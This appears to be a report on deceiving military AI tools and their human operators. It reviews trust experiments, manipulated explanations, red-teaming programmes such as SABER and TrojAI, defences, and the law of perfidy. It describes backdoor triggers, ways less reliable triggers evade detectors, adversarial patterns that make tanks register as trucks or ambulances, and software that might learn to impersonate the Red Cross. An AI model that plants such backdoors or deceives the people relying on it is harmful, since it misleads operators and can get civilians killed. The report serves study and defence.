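On hard questions, participants trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. The same was true in medicine and business, where an answer may depend on a fact that a layperson cannot check. In mathematics, they could follow the reasoning and sometimes find the mistake. Much intelligence work is closer to the medical questions, since an analyst often cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a brigade has moved.

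The gap also varied with age and education. It was −0.14 among participants aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 among those over 65, a small group. People without a degree had a gap of −0.19, compared with −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI beforehand among the most vulnerable, but by the study's own measure this group was relatively good at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rated wrong answers a fairly high 4.61 on average but right answers 5.78, and the resulting gap of −1.17 was one of the largest.

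The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations, statistics or formulas. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. With the most effective combination of styles, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. However, the study compared 126 combinations, with an average of about 50 ratings of wrong answers for each, so the top combination's lead is probably partly due to chance.

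Participants reported how much they trusted the AI but made no decisions of their own, so the study does not show how many would have acted on the wrong answers. Their average trust was modest, at about 4.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. The AI was wrong in three-quarters of the cases, far more often than any tool an army would keep in service, and participants' trust declined slightly as they went on.

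In the group's own model of reliance, the last experience counts heavily, so a wrong answer should have lowered trust in the next one. In these data it had almost no effect, perhaps because participants, in the procedure as described, were not told which answers had been wrong. Fan and colleagues did find that trust fell after a run of detected attacks, from 4.1 after one to nearly 2 after ten. But they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant gave a rating of 3 or less. Participants who gave ten such ratings in a row probably tend to give low ratings anyway, so this is weak evidence that the attacks lowered their trust.

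### Explanations that steer a decision

Li and Yin's 2024 study, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured participants' decisions. Each participant worked on one of four civilian tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in a text, or detecting toxic language in a text. The study used explanations that show how much each piece of information contributed to the AI's recommendation. For an income prediction, for instance, the explanation might give a high score to education and a low one to age.

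The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to such explanations and trained a model to predict their decisions. They then used the model to alter the scores so as to push new participants towards chosen answers, without changing the AI's recommendation or having access to the AI. In one test, they tried to make people underestimate women's incomes and overestimate men's.

The altered explanations made decisions somewhat less fair to the targeted groups in every task, though not on every measure. The researchers measured fairness by comparing false positive and false negative errors between groups. The difference in false positives grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in false negatives grew significantly in the task on biased texts. The effect was weaker in the toxic language task.

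Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. The similar average ratings are consistent with that, but some participants may still have noticed something odd. The same technique improved accuracy in three of the four tasks when the researchers used it to steer participants towards the answer most likely to be correct.

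This differs from the false answers in the other experiments, because an operator could receive a correct recommendation and still make a worse decision. The study covered only choices between two answers, in tables and short texts. Li and Yin call for further work on images, where an explanation might be a highlighted area on a satellite photograph. An attacker would also need records of how the enemy's operators had responded to earlier explanations, and a military network should make those records hard to get.

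### From volunteers to trained crews

In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform the aircraft task differently. In a later study with Samotin, they found that cadets did perform it differently. This is the most direct evidence that results from lay participants exaggerate how readily military users defer to the tool, although cadets are students and these ones faced no consequences for wrong answers.

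Knowledge of the subject should also help trained crews. Participants in the 2026 study by Fan and colleagues were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on what they already knew. An experienced imagery analyst knows much more about their subject than an online worker looking at birds does. But the advantage shrinks when the evidence is poor or the analyst has no other source, which is when a tool's advice matters most.

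Training did not prevent the accidents with the Patriot or the *Vincennes*. Working with a good tool may make a crew more vulnerable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. The volunteers in these experiments spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar AI. A crew that has used an accurate detector for a year has had far longer to learn to rely on it.

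It is unclear how higher stakes would affect an operator's trust in the tool. Some of the research that Fan and colleagues reviewed for their 2025 paper found that people become more willing to use AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, while other work found that they inspect its answers more closely. The studies they cite agree more on time pressure, finding that people with a tight deadline tend to follow the AI. A crew that has to approve a target within minutes faces both high stakes and little time, a combination that neither the bird task nor the test questions involved.

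Operators in war also learn late, if at all, whether the tool was right. Lu and colleagues' participants could often see for themselves that a gull was not a sparrow, but a targeting team may wait days for a strike assessment, which may itself be wrong. If trust depends on seeing results, it would then change slowly, both after an attack begins and after it ends. Most crews also decide together, and Fan and colleagues point out that a group may strengthen or weaken one member's reliance on the tool in ways that experiments on individuals cannot capture.

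None of these experiments tested a trained crew that had worked with an accurate tool for weeks before the tool was attacked without warning. That would be the most informative test, because the crew's skill should make them harder to mislead than the volunteers, but their experience with a reliable tool might make them easier to mislead.

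## Testing for deception and making human-machine teams harder to fool

Outside researchers can rarely run such a test, because only armed forces and intelligence agencies have crews who have used a military tool for weeks. Those organisations could do it by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary to test a system. Red teams have so far mostly attacked models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army officer who runs a red-teaming programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, calls existing work "overly focused on the model". He points out that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links, but he does not mention the operator who reads the output.

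### Testing a tool together with its users

Suppose an agency wants to test the assistant its analysts use to track enemy brigades. It copies the assistant and its documents onto a separate network so planted reports cannot leak into real intelligence. It then prepares cases with known answers, and the analysts work through them for several weeks without interference. Then a red team attacks on days that only the organisers know.

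The organisers have to decide what the red team may alter. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points at which an attacker could interfere with a battlefield AI system, including the sensors, the stored data and the model. To test an analysis tool, the red team might plant a false report, hide text in a web page, stage a scene for a drone or change the explanation that comes with an answer. It should have only the access a real enemy could get, because an attack that relies on the database password shows little about what an enemy could do if limited to posting on social media.

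The analysts should agree beforehand to tests that may involve deception, but they shouldn't know when one is under way. People who expect fakes look for them and would probably catch more than a busy analyst does. Testers could warn a second group to measure how many more attacks it notices and how many more genuine reports it rejects.

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Machine error | Compare the tool's answers with the truth, with and without the attack |
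| Human error | Give the same cases to analysts who don't have the tool |
| Final decision | Record what the team reports or recommends, and whether that would help the deceiver |
| Time to detection | Count from the first planted item until somebody reports a problem, and include the teams that never do |
| Later reliance | On a sample of cases before and after the attack, ask for the analyst's answer first, then count how often the analyst switches to the tool's |

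Testers need a separate group to measure human error, because asking analysts for their own answer before they see the tool's is itself a defence against deception. Asking this in every case would change the behaviour under test.

Testing the model alone can lead an agency to buy the wrong tool. In a hypothetical example, tool A is wrong in 60 of 100 attacked cases, but its mistakes look odd and analysts overrule 50 of them. Tool B is wrong in only 30 cases, but its mistakes are plausible and analysts overrule only 5. B makes half as many mistakes on its own, yet analysts act on 25 wrong answers from B and only 10 from A. The comparison also has to include right answers that analysts reject. If A's odd mistakes led analysts to reject 20 of its 40 right answers, they would make 30 errors with A, and B would be the better choice.

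The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out that no test can cover every possible backdoor trigger. It suggests that testers use a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and check whether the monitoring software detects the failure. A red team could test operators the same way, by planting a known fault and recording who reports it and how soon.

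### What GARD, SABER and TrojAI tested

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) looked for ways to protect models against altered inputs. According to DARPA's official summary, *GARD*, earlier defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. GARD's teams built Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and then alter the scenario to see whether the defence still works (DARPA, 2021). The programme also released a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset for studying printed patches.

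The official summary does not cover how well the defences worked. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures. These tools test models and would not show whether an operator noticed a mistake.

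Bastian's programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves testing out of the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks when they controlled the data and had access to the model, so their results may not hold in real operations. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

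SABER plans two exercises of nine months each, the first with a ground vehicle that drives itself and the second with a drone. Its red team can combine physical tricks, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model. Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

**R = 1 / (w₁ × P + w₂ × T + w₃ × C)**

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, while T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled for comparison. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, which makes P 0.4, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the red team learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises by a third, to 3.3, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. That increase is well above the 20 percent improvement that the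 programme requires by the third experiment.

The main measures are the vehicle's speed and whether the drone completes its mission. Neither would show whether an analyst believed a false report. No SABER results appear to be public yet, and the programme should run into 2027 on its 24-month schedule.

More is public about TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams built detectors to separate models with planted backdoors from clean ones. The teams worked on finished models because organisations often obtain a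 model without seeing its training data.

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's numerical settings, is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but it takes far more computing.

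The detectors also flag some clean models, so a positive result doesn't prove sabotage. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass has an accidental weakness that an enemy could exploit much like a planted trigger. Developers also can't be sure of repairing a model, because the methods that Reese and colleagues tested reduce a backdoor's effect but may not remove it.

Backdoors can be much harder to find when their triggers work less reliably. In one contest with language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing. The testers then tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. But in smaller models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. A deceiver may well accept a trigger that sometimes fails if it is harder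 to find.

NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the contest's leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset it was tested on. The programme also left gaps for larger language models, including those with more than seven billion parameters, and for AI agents. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models.

### Red-teaming language models at the Pentagon

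The Pentagon has had future users of language models look for faults in them. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) describes a pilot run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models as clinical note summarisers and medical advice chatbots.

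The count of 800 findings doesn't show how often the models failed, and some of the findings may be biases unrelated to deception. The clinicians knew the job and could recognise a bad summary, which is an advantage over a team of computer specialists. But they were searching for faults, whereas in a test of deception researchers would watch them treat patients while somebody else tampered with the notes.

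The Pentagon now uses language models on a much larger scale. It approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The following month, its AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the security test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests included planted documents or measured what users did with the answers.

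### The RAID experiments and the value of a second reader

In 2005, DARPA compared people and software as detectors of deception in two experiments, described by Ownby and Kott (2006) in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*. The software was a program called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). In a simulated city, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 small teams of insurgents controlled by five experienced players. The commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's predictions and once with a staff of four experts.

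The design guarded against several sources of bias. The insurgent players didn't know whether they faced the software or the staff, and they still couldn't tell when interviewed afterwards. The organisers varied which version came first and discarded a few pairs of games in which the procedure went wrong. Both commanders outlined their plans to the organisers beforehand.

During the experiments, the insurgent players attempted nine feints, moves meant to draw attention away from the real action. The software identified four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott call this encouraging but not statistically significant. If those were the true detection rates, testers would need about 300 feints each for the software and the staff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

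For an army that wants both the software and the staff, it matters more whether they caught the same feints. A second reader, meaning a person or program that examines the evidence independently, helps only by catching what the first one missed. If both had watched the same nine feints, the total would be

**feints caught by either = 4 + 3 − feints caught by both**

If the three feints the staff caught were all among the four the software caught, adding the staff would have gained nothing and five feints would still have got through. If there was no overlap, the two together would have caught seven. If the staff and the software detected feints independently, together they would have caught between five and six on average.

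The experiments cannot show which of these is closest, because the software and the staff played separate games. The insurgents could move differently in each, so a feint in one game might have no counterpart in the other. Ownby and Kott don't compare individual feints or say how the nine were divided between the two sets of games. They also don't discuss false alarms, which a second reader would also increase.

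TrojAI provides some indirect evidence that it helps to combine different readers, such as an operator and an AI tool. Combinations of detectors from several research teams did better than combinations from a single team, presumably because detectors from different teams missed different backdoors. A deceiver would try to undo that advantage with a trick that misleads both the operator and the tool.

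RAID's other results were mixed. On average, its predictions of where the insurgents would go were about twice as accurate as the staff's, and it recognised hesitant enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games, but if RAID made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 24 percent of the time. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the games did not test whether they would have chosen to rely on it. Both sides could see every unit on the map, so neither could use decoys or hidden forces. Ownby and Kott planned to remove this full visibility in the next phase.

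### Combining different sensors

Requiring several sensors to agree exposes more decoys, but it can also reduce the number of real targets the tool reports. In an invented example, a camera identifies 90 percent of real launchers and 60 percent of decoys as launchers. A thermal sensor does the same for 80 percent of real launchers and 50 percent of decoys, independently of the camera.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real launchers reported | Decoys reported |
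|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 72% | 30% |
| Either sensor is enough | 98% | 80% |

Requiring agreement removes most of the decoys, but it also misses more than a quarter of the real launchers. An army that fears a surprise attack may prefer the false alarms. It could also send disagreements to an analyst, who would then have to examine 26 percent of the real launchers and half the decoys.

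The argument for combining sensors is based mostly on physical reasoning about what each one detects. There seems to be no public experiment comparing how crews with one sensor and crews with several respond to the same deception. The sensors have to measure different things, because a decoy drone with the right radar echo would still fool two radars.

### Recording where data came from

Records of origin help investigators trace false training labels, and they can also cover the reports that an assistant reads. The assistant could then group articles that copy the same report, so the analyst would count them only once. Reese and colleagues recommend checking the origin of models as well as data, but add that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that developers depend on.

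Such records do not show whether a scene was staged, and strict rules about them cause warnings to be missed. If an assistant ignores every source without a known history, it will ignore a villager whose first post shows tanks on the road. Labelling that post as unverified would be safer than discarding it, as long as the label also appears in the summary.

An agency can do most of the work of recording its material's origins before an analyst asks a question, so this need not slow decisions much. Recording origins is harder for material that the agency collected years ago without keeping records.

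### Training models against attacks

Developers can also train a model on attacks. They alter images, label them correctly and mix them with ordinary ones in the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. The National Academies recommend doing this with successful attacks that a red team finds, so that the next version of the model is ready for them.

The model becomes more resistant to the attacks used in its training, but a new pattern may still mislead it. GARD aimed to defend against broad categories of attack because of this weakness. The experiments with altered photographs suggested that some patterns that still mislead the model may also mislead people.

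Retraining a model on decoys takes none of the operator's time once the model is in use. But the model needs new tests after each round, because retraining can also make it miss real launchers.

### Letting operators see the raw input

An operator who can open the original video, recording or document has a chance to catch errors that only the machine makes. But the system must keep the exact material the tool received, because a website may send the operator a different page from the one it sent the tool.

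Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, explains that an operator can check a model's claim that an object is a tank by looking at the sensor data, but no such data exist for a forecast of what the enemy will do tomorrow or a proposed plan of attack. Even the outcome may not show whether the model's output was sound, because a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

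Checking the original video also takes time. If each decision needed one minute with the video, the US Army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour would require about 17 people. Access to the video alone does little about objects that the tool misses.

Random checks of footage in which the tool found nothing would help against repeated attacks. If analysts watch a random 2 percent of that footage, they have only a 2 percent chance of seeing one particular hidden truck. If the enemy hides 100 trucks at different times, the chance that at least one falls in the checked footage is

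**1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87**

An enemy who saves the trick for a single important night would probably escape this check.

### Asking for a human judgment first

Analysts who write down their own answer before seeing the tool's form their first impression independently. If the two answers differ, the team can see the disagreement and has a reason to look again. In the terms of the RAID example, the analyst becomes a second reader rather than someone who approves the first reader's work.

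Answering first does not ensure that the analyst sticks to a correct answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and they still gave way in roughly half of the disagreements.

To get answers that are independent of the tool, the agency has to pay analysts to do work that it bought the tool to avoid. If it asks for these answers in one case out of ten, it keeps most of the speed and gives analysts practice, which also addresses Pikner's warning that they lose their skills. The sample should include cases where the tool raised no alert. Even one extra reading may take too long for an incoming missile, so this defence suits slower work such as assessing where a brigade has gone.

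### Checking on the ground

Nicholas Krohley, a specialist in intelligence analysis, wants people who have seen a place to provide a check on what AI tools conclude about it (*Anchoring Intelligence*, 2025). Krohley argues that the US military depends on public posts, satellite images and news reports to understand civilian populations, and that AI agents will fill the internet with fake ones. Krohley thinks the military should use its own AI to filter out the fakes, but that it also needs a regular supply of first-hand reports.

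Krohley wants soldiers who meet local people to write up what they think is happening, in a standard form that AI tools can use. American forces have long told soldiers that each of them is a sensor, and Krohley objects that this treats them as collectors of data who leave the interpretation to others. Krohley also wants academics to work beside soldiers in the field. A tool could then compare a surge of angry posts about a town with a report from somebody who was there that morning.

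The article makes an argument but reports no tests. Its claim that human observation is the only reliable way to detect synthetic material is too strong, since an image from a second satellite can also expose a forged one. A dummy launcher can fool people on the ground, and they can repeat rumours. They also can't enter many of the places that matter most, such as an enemy port.

Checking a site in person may take days and put people in danger, and the deceiver may be trying to provoke the visit. When Maurin's false radio call drew soldiers out to check the trench at Kotlyne, their appearance showed his unit which side held it. Ground checks are therefore better for testing a tool's general picture of an area, or a few important reports, than for confirming every target.

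### Adjusting the tool to the operator's trust

An assistant could also adapt to how much its user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

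Trust affected how the doctors used the AI's advice. In cases where the doctor had first disagreed with the AI, doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. In the same set of cases, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

The researchers then had the assistant respond to the last trust rating. It gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance, meaning both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38 percent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 percent. The groups were small, with 30 people in each for the science questions and 20 doctors in each for the diagnoses. The results were similar when a real language model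 replaced the simulated assistant used in most of the study.

Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance but did not reduce under-reliance. The US Army's target is one decision every 3.6 seconds, so even a ten-second pause would nearly quadruple the time per decision.

The study did not test the assistant under attack, when half of the method could mislead the user. If planted documents corrupted an intelligence assistant, an analyst might be right to lose trust in it, but the assistant would respond to the low trust rating by arguing for its false answer. Giving reasons to doubt an answer seems safer under attack, although it could also lead an analyst to dismiss a correct warning.

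An intelligence agency would also find the method hard to copy because participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas analysts may wait weeks for it or never find out. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour alone, but the estimates were not accurate enough, so the tool would have to keep interrupting analysts to ask how much they trust it.

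### Training officers to overrule the tool

The Chinese military's press recommends drills in which officers practise rejecting bad advice from AI. Singer and Graham describe an April 2025 article in PLA Daily warning that commanders could become dependent on AI. It proposed adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which people using AI tools must notice when the advice is wrong. Later articles suggested that instructors record when an officer overrules a faulty algorithm and have the officer explain why.

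Asking for the reason separates an officer who spotted a false report from one who distrusts all software. But these are mostly recommendations, and neither the articles nor Singer and Graham provide results. It is not known how many units train this way or whether their officers have improved.

Such drills also need many cases in which the tool is right. Suppose trained officers overrule 80 percent of wrong recommendations but also 10 percent of right ones. If the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 ordinary cases, they correct 40 mistakes and reject 95 right recommendations. If an attack makes it wrong in 600 of 1,000 cases, they correct 480 mistakes and reject only 40 right recommendations. Officers who practised only under attack would therefore seem excellent at judging the tool's advice, but might reject many right recommendations in ordinary conditions.

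Singer and Graham recommend that American units train against opponents who have their own AI-assisted reconnaissance and deception equipment, with real and fake targets in every major exercise. Unlike most of the other defences, this training takes time before a war and may save time during it, if officers learn which warnings are worth checking again.

### Assessing people, tools and data together

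Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures by how well it suits the situation it works in. Pfaff argues that past accuracy is not enough because it is a poor guide to forecasts, and that an operator's sense that an answer seems right can reinforce a bias. The proposal covers representational fit (whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand), inferential fit (whether it helps people form plausible explanations) and adaptive fit (whether decisions improve with feedback).

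In Pfaff's opening example, a model reports that some armoured vehicles are spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers on duty suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They have the model search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support one explanation or the other, and it revises its assessment as evidence arrives.

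A test of the model alone might record only whether it had flagged the odd formation. Pfaff's approach would also assess whether the soldiers thought of the right explanations and looked for evidence that could distinguish between them. This is close to what a red team would need to measure, although a commander with two minutes to decide could not complete all of those steps. The framework would still have to include attacks to test for deception, since a team could score well on all three kinds of fit when no enemy was trying to mislead it.

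Adaptive fit is the hardest of the three to judge in war, because the enemy can falsify the feedback too. If a dummy tank burns convincingly when a missile hits it, the crew will record a success, and developers may add images of the dummy to the next training set, labeled as a real tank.

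## Ruses, perfidy and civilian harm when the deceived party is a machine

An army may lawfully set out dummy tanks, whether they fool a crew or the crew's software. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the enemy troops who come to negotiate. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit it against a machine.

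### What the rule requires

Perfidy means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law of armed conflict entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with intent to betray that confidence. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a reference page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists four conditions for the prohibition to apply. The deception must concern a protection that the law specifically provides, such as that of medical units. It must invite the adversary's confidence in that protection, the deceiver must intentionally betray that confidence, and the adversary must be killed or injured as a result.

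States disagree about whether capture also counts under customary law, which binds even countries that have not joined the treaty. The United States, which has not joined, thinks capture does not count, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it does. Damage to property alone is not enough, so a fake ambulance that blew up an unstaffed radar would fall outside the rule. Painting a red cross on the ambulance would still be illegal, because a separate rule forbids any misuse of the white flag and recognised emblems, whatever the result.

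A killing can be perfidy even if the victim was not the person deceived. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy offering to surrender at a certain place, then ambushes the troops who arrive. This is perfidy even if none of those troops knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them.

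### A tank that registers as a truck

Suppose a pattern makes the enemy's detector label a tank as a truck. The enemy holds fire, and the tank gets close enough to kill several soldiers. If the label means an army truck, this is a lawful ruse. The enemy could legally have attacked an army truck too, so the label did not invite confidence in any legal protection.

If the label means a civilian truck, the case is much harder, because the treaty lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. Price distinguishes this from blending into a civilian background, which is lawful. A tank under a grey net beside a warehouse is blending in, whereas a tank disguised as a delivery lorry to get within range is feigning civilian status. Many detectors use the label "truck" for both military and civilian trucks, so it matters how the enemy's software uses the label and whether the deceiver knew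 that it treated trucks as civilian.

A deception can make the enemy hold fire without involving legal protection. In one hypothetical incident in CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a state hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two armies. Enemy pilots then suspend an attack because the target appears to be their own side, and their troops on the ground suffer heavy losses. The centre concludes that this is not perfidy, because the law of armed conflict does not protect an army from its own fire. It is disputed whether the swap breaks the separate rule against using the enemy's flags and insignia, because the symbols exist only on a screen.

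### A tank that registers as an ambulance

Now suppose the pattern makes the detector report an ambulance, as its designers intended, although anyone who looks at the video sees a tank. The tank again kills soldiers. Ambulances have specific legal protection, so the only condition in doubt is whether the pattern invited the adversary's confidence. On a narrow reading of Article 37, the pattern must deceive a person. On a broader reading, based on the rule's purpose, deceiving software that acts for a person is enough.

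| How the enemy uses the detector | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| An officer sees only the label and orders troops to hold fire | Probably perfidy | Perfidy |
| The software removes ambulances from the target list before an officer sees it | Probably not perfidy | Perfidy |
| An autonomous weapon holds fire without consulting anyone | Not perfidy | Perfidy |

The first row resembles the false offer of surrender, because a person believed something untrue about protected status. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute asks whether a commander's presence would change the legal assessment, and leaves the question open.

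In the second row, the officer relied on the list but formed no belief about an ambulance. Price accepts a similar result in a hypothetical case where malware posing as a manufacturer's update changes a pacemaker's settings without giving the owner a chance to approve or refuse it. Price does not consider this perfidy, because it deceived nobody.

If the officer opens the video, sees the tank and destroys it, the deception has failed. Article 37 does not explicitly mention failed attempts. The ICRC's commentary says the prohibition covers them, but the Tallinn Manual reports that its experts were divided on this.

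The rule on emblems may not help in the ambulance case either, because people looking at the tank would not see a red cross. Price proposes extending that rule to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine, but states have not adopted the proposal.

### Whether a machine's reliance is enough

The text of the law supports the narrow reading. Price notes that Article 37 refers to an adversary who can be killed or injured and who can "believe" something. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime likewise requires that the perpetrator invited the confidence of "one or more persons". A program that accepts a false signal has carried out its instructions, and Price sees no meaningful way to ask whether it trusted the signal.

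Most of the Tallinn experts nevertheless took the broader view, calling it perfidy in a case where malware kills someone by deceiving a pacemaker. CCDCOE describes the same split over a hacked insulin pump. The attackers pose as a medical provider and give an enemy commander a fatal overdose, without anyone on the commander's side making a judgment.

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), by Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei, makes the fullest recent case for the broader reading. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defenders' software classifies it as medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy releases armed drones that kill the defenders. White and colleagues argue that, for the purposes of perfidy, software has relied on a signal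 if the signal led it to hold back an otherwise lawful attack.

They base this on what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's software spares ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. If the law permitted the imitation, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore medical signals, and real patients would die.

Price replies that armies should guard their own systems. The law lets a soldier use a stolen enemy password but not fight in an enemy uniform, because armies can keep passwords secret and change them, while uniforms must stay visible and constant. By that logic, faking an ambulance with a painted pattern that fools a detector may deserve different treatment from faking one with a humanitarian code. An army can retrain the detector, much as it would change a password. But humanitarian codes must stay public and constant to protect anyone,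 so the password comparison does not justify imitating them.

Price also argues that a broader rule would be unworkable in computer networks, where nearly everything is civilian and malware has to resemble ordinary code. The argument is weaker for vehicles on a road, since a tank can hide in many ways without imitating an ambulance.

White and colleagues present their reading as existing law, citing the British military manual's statement of the rule's purpose and the ICRC commentary. They cite no court decision or government position that applies the rule to a deceived machine, so their reading is still a scholarly proposal. Velenczei's own position has changed. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, August 2025) concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings, though it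 also called for the law to be re-examined.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is cautious about applying words such as "confidence" and "belief" to machines. Velenczei recounts his example of an AI weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy who misuses the flag to attack. Whether a machine can believe something matters less in that case, because misusing the flag is illegal anyway. It matters most when only the machine would respond to the signal.

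### Whose intent counts

A crime requires intent and knowledge, and Boothby (2025) notes in *AI Warfare and the Law* that software does not have criminal responsibility. White and colleagues therefore look at the intent of the people who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system. Someone who orders a pattern that makes tanks register as ambulances, so that the tanks can get close and fire, plainly intends to exploit the protection given to ambulances.

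Intent is harder to establish when the deceiver cannot see the label that the enemy's system assigns. Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff. The designers may know only that the tank doesn't shoot people who wear the glasses. Records of the design work could help show intent. If the designers developed the pattern on a copy of the enemy's model, they probably saw which label it produced. A commander who kept using the glasses after learning why they work could hardly claim ignorance.

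A machine might also learn this kind of deception without anyone planning it. According to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese warn that software defending a military network could learn that posing as a Red Cross website makes attackers stop. They describe a theoretical risk. White and colleagues leave such behaviour out of their definition of perfidy and do not settle how much a commander must foresee before becoming responsible for it.

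### Civilians struck because a tool was misled

A lawful ruse can still put civilians in danger. During the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists, known as Ruperts, over several inhabited places to draw German forces away from the beaches. If the Germans had shelled a village because of the dummies, both sides would have contributed to the deaths. Corn uses this example in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (July 2026) to show that the problem is older than AI. A modern army might use false signals to make an enemy's software report a headquarters in a town that has none.

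The comparison is limited because the 1977 treaty did not exist in 1944. German troops who reached a dummy could also see what it was, whereas an attacker may fire a missile at a building wrongly shown on a screen as a headquarters before anyone has looked at the building.

Corn thinks responsibility may depend on how much control the deceiver has over the enemy's weapon. Corn cites the Oslo Manual, another non-binding expert study, under which a person who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use for as long as the control lasts. A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and directs it at a hospital is responsible for that attack. Corrupting the enemy's decisions without taking over the weapon is much harder to describe as control.

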